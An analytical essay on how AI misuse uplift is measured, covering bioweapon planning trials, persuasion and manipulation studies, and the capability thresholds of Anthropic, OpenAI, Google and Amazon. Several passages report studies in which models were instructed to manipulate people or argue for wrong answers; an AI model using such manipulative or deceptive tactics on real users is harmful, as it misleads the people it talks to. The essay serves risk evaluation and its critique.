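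The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 doesn't list the virology protocol trial. Anthropic instead ran a chemistry trial, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, and reported "significant uplift" without giving scores. It also repeated the scenario exercise with five teams of three, and all five teams' plans had critical gaps. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic ran only automated tests, because the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. Exercises with people resumed before the release of Mythos 5.1 in September, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment.

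The strongest result in the June card came from an exercise about protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using LLMs. Two of the three non-expert teams beat all three expert teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the experts' advantage. It may have, but every team used the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been without it. If all six teams had been equally good, there would still have been a one in five chance of non-expert teams taking the top two places.

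Graders also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams took 16 hours. At eight hours to the day, that would be a 36-fold speed-up, or an 18-fold one if the graders were thinking of a person working alone, since each team had two members. Either figure would be much larger than any ratio Anthropic has published from its controlled trials, but both rely on a guess, because nobody did the work without AI.

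## Persuasion studies measure the audience, not the user

In the biology and cyber trials, researchers gave some people an AI system and scored those same people. In most persuasion trials, they score somebody else. They instruct a chatbot to argue for a position, pay members of the public to talk to it, and measure whether those people change their minds. The person who might misuse the chatbot, such as a propagandist, takes no part. (The phishing studies had the same design, with the researchers as the attackers.)

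A persuasion trial estimates how much an AI persuades an audience when researchers operate it. To calculate uplift, we would also need to know how much a propagandist could have persuaded the same audience without the AI. Some trials come closer by including human persuaders, but others compare the AI only with an unrelated chat or written arguments.

### An 81.7% increase in odds

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people in the US hold ten-minute written debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a topic against another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In some debates, the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had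 81.7% higher odds (95% interval 26.3% to 161.4%) of reporting greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without it.

This is an increase in odds, so if human opponents won over 30% of people, GPT-4 would win over about 44%, not 55%.

The raw averages look more modest. People who debated humans moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's view, while people who debated the informed GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. The gap is 0.36 points on a scale that spans four points, and more than half of it comes from the movement away from human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this movement, because participants wrote arguments for their assigned side before reading any from the other. No group rated a topic twice without debating it, so the study can't show how either kind of debate compares with no debate.

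Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage in odds was 21.3%, which was not statistically significant. The abstract reports both results correctly, but the discussion section goes further and states that LLMs "significantly outperform human participants across every topic and demographic". *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares an author with the debate study, cites the published version as showing that LLMs "had a higher probability of increasing agreement" than humans. This gets the direction right but leaves out that the significant result in the working paper depended on personal information.

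Personalising the arguments may matter less than the debates suggest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

### One AI against several controls

Kobi Hackenburg, the first author of that paper and of the petition study, also led *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In that study, leading AI models and several kinds of people tried to change survey participants' views on ten UK policies by text chat. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table gives effects in points on that scale, and its last column divides the AI's effect by the comparison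 group's.

| Comparison group | Its own effect | AI's lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | 0 | about 13 | undefined |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The AI's effect is about 13 points throughout, so anyone who quotes its lead has to name the opponent. Even its lead over the debaters has been published as both 4.6 points, using the AI's average effect over three experiments, and 6.0 points, using only the experiment in which these debaters took part.

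The AI's lead also depends on the medium. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The lead disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, though the debaters had also received extra coaching by then. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so a human campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might do better than the debaters did.

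The control can also be a written message. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. The message therefore moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10. For a propagandist who could post the message anyway, the conversation adds only about 3 points.

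Google DeepMind's trials show how much a persuasive control can matter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the AI groups, the model argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, but it also publishes the counts needed to calculate rates. Among people who started out neutral or leaning towards the favoured side, the table shows the share who moved at least halfway from their starting position to the end of the scale. The AI figures are for the model when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

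| Topic | Cards | AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 17% | 49% | 32 points | 4.8 |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Health supplements | 58% | 59% | 1 point | 1.04 |

The AI's success rate was highest on health and lowest on investments, but the odds ratios are in the reverse order because the cards were so much more persuasive on health. Akbulut and colleagues describe AI manipulation as most effective in finance and least effective in health, and acknowledge that the cards could partly explain this. On this measure, the cards explain the whole ordering. But they are not the full explanation, because among people who started out opposed, the AI's own success rate was also highest on investments, at 65%.

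A comparison can also leave out the control even when the study has one. Liu and colleagues gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive, argued for the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the humans argued for 59.9% of the time, a ratio of 1.1. Because the assignment was random, someone who ignored the persuader would still have chosen that answer about half the time. Measured from 50%, the gains are 17.5 and 9.9 points, which makes Claude 1.8 times as persuasive as the humans.

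*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies of AI and human persuaders to context, which is unsurprising given how many comparisons are possible.

### Points, odds and signatures

Researchers often call a shift on a 0–100 attitude scale a change in "percentage points", which makes it sound like a share of people. If anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, an average shift of 10 points can add many supporters or none, depending on where people started and how far each of them moved.

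| What happens to 100 people | Average shift | New supporters |
|---|---|---|
| All move from 30 to 40 | 10 points | 0 |
| Twenty move from 30 to 80 and the rest stay put | 10 points | 20 |
| All move from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100 |

Odds of agreement can't be compared across studies either, because they depend on how many people were already close to agreeing. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI led by 5 to 8 points on the attitude scale. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. A newspaper could fairly report the AI's advantage as about 5 points on the attitude scale or about 16 percentage points in support.

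Getting people to act is also different from changing their opinions. In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the conversation and the second tested eight. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match.

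Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With 15 versions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and with eight it has to exceed about 0.7, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The results for one strategy give a better reason to doubt that opinion scores predict action. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for the best). Opinions also shifted mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who did, and supporters can sign without any change in their opinion scores.

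Even two petition figures may not be comparable. By the counts that Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published, about 40% of people agreed to sign a petition for the AI's side after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 34% of a control group that read cards with persuasive arguments. That gap of 7 points is about a third of the 19.7 points in Hackenburg's study, but Hackenburg's control group had discussed an unrelated topic. The petitions also differed. Akbulut's participants thought they were signing anonymously, on behalf of organisations that the researchers had invented, while Hackenburg's had to enter a name and email address on a real petition.

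Donations are measured in yet another unit. In the last experiment of the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised donations by 21.3 "percentage points" and the canvassers by 6.6. These are percentages of the bonus, or about 21 pence and 7 pence per person. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

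The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that figure is imprecise because the interval around the canvassers' 6.6 runs from 1.5 to 11.6. On opinions, the AI was 1.9 times as effective as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

A few studies use no human audience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has AI models try to change the opinion of a simulated voter, played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and finds that nearly all of them succeed more than half the time. These success rates are convenient for ranking models, but they measure how easily o4-mini changes its answer.

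### Starting opinions and the choice of issue

Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points. In the 2025 experiments, conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. Having less room to move up could explain part of that difference, though people who already agree may also have heard most of the arguments before.

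Researchers can give scores more room to move by choosing suitable issues. For the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten positions with moderate public support so that scores would not cluster at the ends of the scale. Salvi and colleagues started with 60 topics, removed the ten on which people agreed most, and then the 20 that were hardest to debate. These choices make sense for an experiment, but they select topics on which opinions can move. A propagandist may care about an issue on which nearly everyone has already made up their mind.

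The quiz by Liu and colleagues shows that which effect looks larger can depend on how far scores could move in each direction. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised that by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Measured in points, it seems to have been better at deceiving people than at helping them. The order reverses when each effect is measured as a share of the largest possible change, because accuracy could rise by only 29.8 points but could fall by 70.2. Claude achieved 41% of the possible improvement and 22% of the possible damage.

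### Fading effects and paid attention

Most persuasion figures come from a questionnaire that people fill in right after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their 2025 participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The longest follow-up was 5 to 10 months after the contest with human persuaders.

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later |
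|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

The AI's lead shrank by almost three quarters. But the ratio of the AI's effect to the humans' effect rose from 1.8 to nearly five, only because the humans' effect had almost vanished. The interval for the humans' later effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9, which includes zero, so the later ratio is meaningless. The effect on donations had also faded. When the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

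Some beliefs may stay changed for longer. According to the survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 21% (relative, not 21 points), and the effect lasted at least two months.

Paying people to listen is another artificial feature of these experiments. Participants in the 2026 contest earned about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation about Save the Children cost the researchers about £2 per participant, and the AI's arguments raised an extra 21 pence. A real campaign has to get people's attention in some other way, and many people would close the chat.

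*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an attempt to do without this captive audience. A chatbot was supposed to bring up universal basic income during people's ordinary conversations with it. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the treatment group. The researchers then changed the platform to give it more chances to raise the topic, but by the end it had done so with only 60%.

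The estimated effect of 1 percentage point is an average over everyone in the treatment group, including the 40% who never heard the argument. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was about 1.7 points, with an interval from roughly −2.7 to 6.2. Even the top of that interval is well below the 9.4 points from paid conversations, so low exposure explains only part of the gap. Shorter or less direct arguments, the topic, and fading of the effect over time could all have contributed to the rest.

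### Accurate and inaccurate claims

A shift in opinion doesn't show whether the audience became better or worse informed. In the 2025 experiments, the AI's arguments were most persuasive when they contained many factual claims. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Google DeepMind found something similar. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when only given a goal, yet the two versions usually did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

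A propagandist may therefore gain little by telling the AI to lie, but may not lose much if it does. In the contest with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. Two AIs could each move opinion by 10 points, one with true claims and the other with false ones, and they would get the same score in a study that measured only opinions.

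Liu and colleagues could separate these cases because their questions had checkable answers. If they had averaged Claude's truthful and deceptive conversations, they would have found that accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, and Claude would have appeared almost harmless.

### Uplift for a propagandist

To measure uplift as biology trials do, researchers would recruit people to act as propagandists, give half of them an AI, and compare how many members of the public each group won over with the same time and money. None of these studies did that. Akbulut and colleagues state that they did not assess the risk of people using AI to produce content for influence campaigns.

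One part of the 2026 contest comes close to measuring how much an AI improves a human persuader. After losing to the AI, 43 of the elite debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it, review their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. No comparison group practised for eight hours without the tool. Replacing the debaters with the AI added far more, about 6 points before the coaching and 4 after it. A real propagandist would probably consult the AI during a conversation, which the debaters could not do.

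If the AI does the persuading, the user mainly contributes the instructions. In the 2025 experiments, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models with the best instructions moved them by 10.6. An amateur who typed one sentence would therefore have got nearly 80% of the effect of the researchers' best instructions. This suggests that AI could narrow the gap between amateur and professional propagandists, but researchers would need to test amateurs to confirm it.

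A propagandist might also use AI to write more posts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) models a person who checks AI-written posts before publishing them. If checking a post is α times as fast as writing one, and a share p of the AI's posts are usable, then the AI roughly multiplies the person's output by

α × p

The AI saves labour only if the speed of checking its posts relative to writing one's own, multiplied by the share that are usable, is more than 1. Someone who checks the AI's posts five times as fast as they write their own, and can use half of them, publishes 2.5 times as many. If only one in ten is usable, output falls by half. These numbers are invented, and the paper calls its model "a significant oversimplification", but researchers could measure both quantities in an afternoon with a few volunteers. This would measure the uplift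 in posts published, but not whether anybody reads or believes them.

The cost per person persuaded takes the audience into account as well:

(cost of reaching someone + cost of the conversation) / increase in the share of people persuaded

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaigning. For the same money, a campaign with an LLM would persuade 1.4 to 2.1 times as many voters. Of the persuasion figures here, this is the most like a misuse uplift, because it compares what a campaigner could achieve with and without AI. But it comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on the assumptions about costs and effects.

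The cost of reaching people matters most in such a calculation. Suppose an AI conversation costs 5 cents and persuades 10% of people, while a human conversation costs $20 and persuades 7%. If getting someone into a conversation costs another $5, each person persuaded costs about $50 with AI and $357 with a human, or seven times as much. If it costs $100, each person persuaded costs about $1,000 with AI and $1,714 with a human, or only 1.7 times as much. The simulation paper concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them, but that the risk would likely grow as more people used them.

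## What a capability threshold needs from an uplift study

An uplift study produces a number, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their misuse thresholds in words. Their staff have to decide what the number should measure before they can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Depending on the threshold, it could be a gain over some alternative, a fixed level of performance or an amount of expected harm.

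### How three developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds who want known kinds of weapon. That wording implies a gain, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the gain must be or what it should be measured against. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use it to complete a project that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is an absolute level of help, because it depends on whether the model can stand in for the specialist.

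OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the High level for biology and chemistry as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known threats. To reach this level, a model must improve on the 2021 tools and also leave novices able to make the weapon. A model that doubled a negligible chance of success wouldn't qualify.

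The Critical level for hacking is absolute, so no control group is needed to show that a model has reached it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had done so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The level's wording may change, since OpenAI was revising the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

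Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by its damage, so estimating it requires assumptions about attackers that no uplift trial can supply. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says its estimates are highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are so scarce.

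| Threshold | Quantity implied | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | A gain of unstated size | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Absolute level: replaces a leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | A gain that leaves novices able to succeed | Tools of 2021 |
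| OpenAI, Critical, hacking | Absolute level: attacks without step-by-step guidance | Nothing |
| Google, weapons and hacking | Additional expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google, manipulation | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, causing additional expected harm | A world without generative AI |

All of these thresholds depend on expert judgement, because none includes a figure to compare with a trial's result. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind vice president cited Google's own evaluations when she said in July that no model had yet reached the critical level.

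Persuasion figures are even less relevant to capability thresholds. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, and Google labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. A 19.7-point rise in petition signatures therefore can't put a model over any threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why a ratio is not a risk

A rough estimate of how many attacks will succeed is

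expected successes = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

The same success ratio can mean very different numbers of additional attacks. If 100 people try and AI doubles a one-in-ten chance of success, the ratio is 2 and ten more attacks succeed on average. With a starting chance of one in a million, the ratio is still 2, but the average increase is 0.0001 attacks.

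An uplift trial estimates only the last factor in the formula. It can't measure the chance that someone tries, because the researchers have told every participant to try. AI could easily change that chance, for example by making a difficult project look manageable. If AI doubles both the number of people who attempt an attack and each person's chance of success, the number of successes quadruples, but even a perfect trial would measure a ratio of 2.

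The formula can also convert a tolerable risk into a limit on uplift. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and a regulator will accept at most one additional success due to AI per century. Each attempt's chance of success may then rise by no more than 0.01/20, or 0.05 percentage points. As a ratio, this limit varies widely with the control rate.

| Chance of success without AI | Highest acceptable chance with AI | Highest acceptable ratio |
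|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 10.05% | 1.005 |

In its May 2025 trial, Anthropic treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable. If that limit applied to the ratio of real attackers' success rates, it would be stricter than necessary in the top row of the table and far too lax in all the others. For attacks that could kill many more people, the regulator would presumably accept fewer successes, which would lower every ratio in the table.

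No trial of realistic size could detect a change of 0.05 percentage points, so researchers have to measure a larger effect on an easier task and then estimate what it means for a real attack. In a passage of its Claude 4 system card that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic said it was unsure how measured uplift translates into the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The decision about a threshold depends at least as much on that model as on the trial.

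### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A trial rules a danger in if the whole confidence interval lies above the limit, and rules it out if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise the trial is inconclusive. Statistical significance doesn't determine the verdict, because it shows only whether the interval excludes zero. The five invented results below are judged against a limit of 10 percentage points.

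| 95% interval for the gain | Significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 30 points | Yes | Ruled in |
| 3 to 25 points | Yes | Undecided |
| 2 to 8 points | Yes | Ruled out |
| −3 to 4 points | No | Ruled out |
| −15 to 20 points | No | Undecided |

People misread the last row most often. The trial is compatible with a gain twice as large as the limit, even though a headline would report "no significant uplift".

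In undecided cases, a developer's decision depends on where it puts the burden of proof. If it strengthens protections only after a study has shown the danger, a small, noisy trial makes an ordinary release more likely. The same trial makes stronger protections more likely if the developer adds them unless a study has ruled the danger out, which gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift, although it had not demonstrated that the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, and only later concluded that Astra had them.

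Ruling out a modest gain takes a lot of people. The sample-size formula given earlier still works if the denominator is the squared difference between the limit and the true gain. Suppose the limit is a 5-point gain and 5% of the control group succeed. If the AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain that large. If the AI adds 2.5 points, half the limit, the trial needs almost 1,500 per group, whereas the largest laboratory trial so far had 77.

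Researchers also have to set the limit before they see the data, since otherwise they can always pick one just above the interval. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy in October 2024. It explains that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. These are fair objections to writing a particular test into a policy that lasts for years, but a team can still write down its limit before each trial, as Anthropic did in 2025.

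### A bound of 2.62 and a limit of 2.8

In February 2026, Active Site's laboratory trial of novices reported a success ratio of 0.79 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The top of that interval is below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had used nine months earlier, but this does not by itself show that the trial ruled out dangerous uplift by Anthropic's standard.

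But the two ratios compare different things. Anthropic's limit applied to average marks for a written plan, where a ratio of 2.8 meant an average of 70%. The laboratory ratio applies to the share of people who finished the practical work. With a control rate of 6.6%, 2.8 times as many would be about 18%. Anthropic never proposed 2.8 as a safe increase in that share, and by the formula for expected successes, nearly tripling the number of people who can do the work could matter a great deal. (Anthropic's unreachable fivefold line would be no better as a yardstick.)

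With only nine completions in total, the upper end of the interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. A common formula, applied to the published counts, gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.83, with the upper end just above Anthropic's limit of 2.8. One more completion in the AI group would have raised the upper end to about 3.3. For virus production, one of the three core tasks, the trial's published interval goes up to 3.29. Someone who decided after the trial to compare it with Anthropic's limit could therefore have reported either a pass or a failure.

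The result is more reassuring in percentage points. The interval around the difference runs from roughly −9 to 6 points, so the trial gives good evidence against a gain of 15 points on the core sequence. Luca Righetti's METR post uses 15 points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. If the team had set 15 points as its limit in advance, the whole interval would have been well below that limit. This result would apply only to novices using mid-2025 models for those three tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

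### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon did write down a numerical rule. The framework they published in July 2026 starts by specifying who counts as a non-expert and which stages of an attack to test. All the scenarios concern weapons that could cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, the theft and smuggling of material for a weapon. A model then provides "material uplift" if, on at least one measure of plan quality:

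- the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons
- the gain is at least 10% of the measure's range
- both of these hold for plans written from scratch with the model and for earlier plans revised with it

They tested this on a model that Amazon had not yet released. The study had 527 participants, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. Each of the four domains had three groups: one worked with the model, one worked without it, and one revised with it on a second day. The first session lasted six hours and the second four.

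The grading was unusually careful. Staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans so that the 67 expert graders would not know who had used the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or military operations rated every plan, and the team brought in another expert when two ratings were far apart. The experts rated each stage as if all earlier stages had worked. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver a weapon and, except in the nuclear domain, the chance that it would cause mass casualties.

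Amazon combined the material-uplift rule with further tests. One was whether experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist's in at least 10% of cases. Another was whether the average plan made with the model was more likely to succeed than real plots have been. For this comparison, the team used the lower of the technical experts' average and the operational experts' average.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery (historical rate) | Chance of mass casualties (historical rate) |
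|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met the rule for material uplift, and it also passed all the other tests. Before wider release, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. It then retested and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

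The table shows how much a threshold's wording matters. If Amazon had required only expert-level instruction, the model would have crossed the threshold in all four domains. Because Amazon also required a gain over people with a search engine, the model crossed it in only one. In the chemical domain, experts rated 69% of the instruction as expert-level, yet the plans people wrote with the model showed no technical gain over those written without it.

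### Problems with Amazon's rule

The rule has two strengths. It excludes gains that are statistically significant but trivial, and the team chose it before collecting the data. But "10% of the range" is one point on the 11-point scales for accuracy and completeness, and 10 percentage points on the probability scales. A rise in the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9% would therefore not count, while a rise from 50% to 60% would. The two rises add nearly the same number of expected successes, 8 and 10 per 100 attempts, but the one that would not count is a ninefold increase.

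On some measures, the biological plans could not have met the rule. Technical experts estimated that the plans people wrote from scratch with the model had a 7% average chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans written without the model had scored zero, neither gain could have reached 10 points. The model could still have met the rule on other measures, such as accuracy.

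Amazon requires a significant result, so failing to meet its rule doesn't show that there was no uplift. Suppose that scores on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and that the team corrects for 20 comparisons. With 45 people using the model and 90 working without it, a true gain of exactly one point would pass the from-scratch comparison only about 40% of the time. With half as many people, it would pass about 14% of the time. A developer that recruited fewer people would be more likely to find no material uplift. Using many measures has the opposite effect, since passing on any one of them is enough. For the three domains that did not meet the rule, the upper ends of the confidence intervals would show how large a gain the study had excluded.

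Requiring a gain in both comparisons also makes the rule harder to meet, and it is not obvious why both are needed. An attacker who has the model from the start needs it only to help write a plan. The best defence of the requirement is that it guards against flukes, but a model that helped greatly with new plans and barely with revisions would count as providing no material uplift. It is also unclear whether the radiological result showed both gains. Gupta and colleagues list the domain as having met the rule, but in describing the results they mention only a gain for plans written from scratch.

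Comparing the plans with real plots creates a different problem, because the standard is lowest for the types of attack where past attackers did worst. The radiological plans would have failed the delivery test under the biological standard of 26%. The biological plans would have been about level with the radiological standard for delivery and would have passed the one for mass casualties. The radiological delivery rate is also uncertain, since 3 successes in 42 plots are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 2% to about 19%. The test doesn't measure uplift in any case, because it leaves out the control group's plans.

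Nobody carried out any of the plans, so every probability is an expert's guess. Technical experts put the chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6% on average, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. If Amazon had used the higher average, the biological plans would have passed the mass-casualty test and missed the delivery test by one point. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are projections and consider this unavoidable, because researchers can't let anyone carry out an attack. But researchers can test harmless substitutes for some of the steps, as Active Site did. Its results suggest that a better plan may not make someone much more likely to finish the practical work.

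### Which year to compare with

The developers' baselines range from the tools of 2021 to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds only a little risk over the last one while the total keeps growing. If developers also agree on a date, they measure uplift from the same starting point.

Researchers can't exactly recreate a baseline from a past year. Even a search engine without AI summaries will find guides and AI-written text that did not exist in 2021. Comparing with the AI of 2023 would require running the best models of that year, which may belong to a competitor or no longer be available. Participants will also have learned things from chatbots since then. Each of these problems tends to raise the control rate and make the measured uplift smaller than it would be against the baseline the threshold names.

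A current baseline is easier to arrange and shows how much withholding the new model would achieve, which Google and Anthropic both consider after a model has crossed a threshold. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. That may well be true of each release, but suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and using one or more of them raises novices' success rate from 5% to 17%. Each company can correctly report that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, although the three together have added 12 percentage points.

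Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, and it requires approval from its board and an oversight trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision. A fixed baseline seems better for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a current one for deciding how to respond, so a study with only one control group can't serve both purposes.

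### What biology benchmarks can rule out

Most developers' biology testing has no control group. Epoch AI examined the practices of eight companies in June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch found no published information about such evaluations from four of the companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

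Epoch argues that only low benchmark scores are informative. A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably can't help a novice much, but a high score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, because the questions leave out so much of the real task. Benchmarks were therefore useful for ruling out danger while models were weak, but they can't do this now that models outscore experts on most of them.

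The analysis also criticises developers for often withholding details that would not have helped an attacker, such as the range of possible scores. Outsiders therefore had to trust the conclusions of companies with a commercial interest in finding low risk. They also could not compare companies. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

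Epoch's third complaint is that the tests barely covered hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Active Site's trial has since tested hands-on skill, but it gave every participant a laboratory, so the effect of access to one remains largely unexamined. Epoch still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections for Opus 4. The evidence didn't show that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, but it didn't rule it out either.

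### Trials that outlast a model's release

Developers rarely allow enough time to gather better evidence. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio received access. A team could not have completed the eight weeks of laboratory sessions in Active Site's trial in that time, even with participants already recruited. Companies launched four new frontier models while that trial was running.

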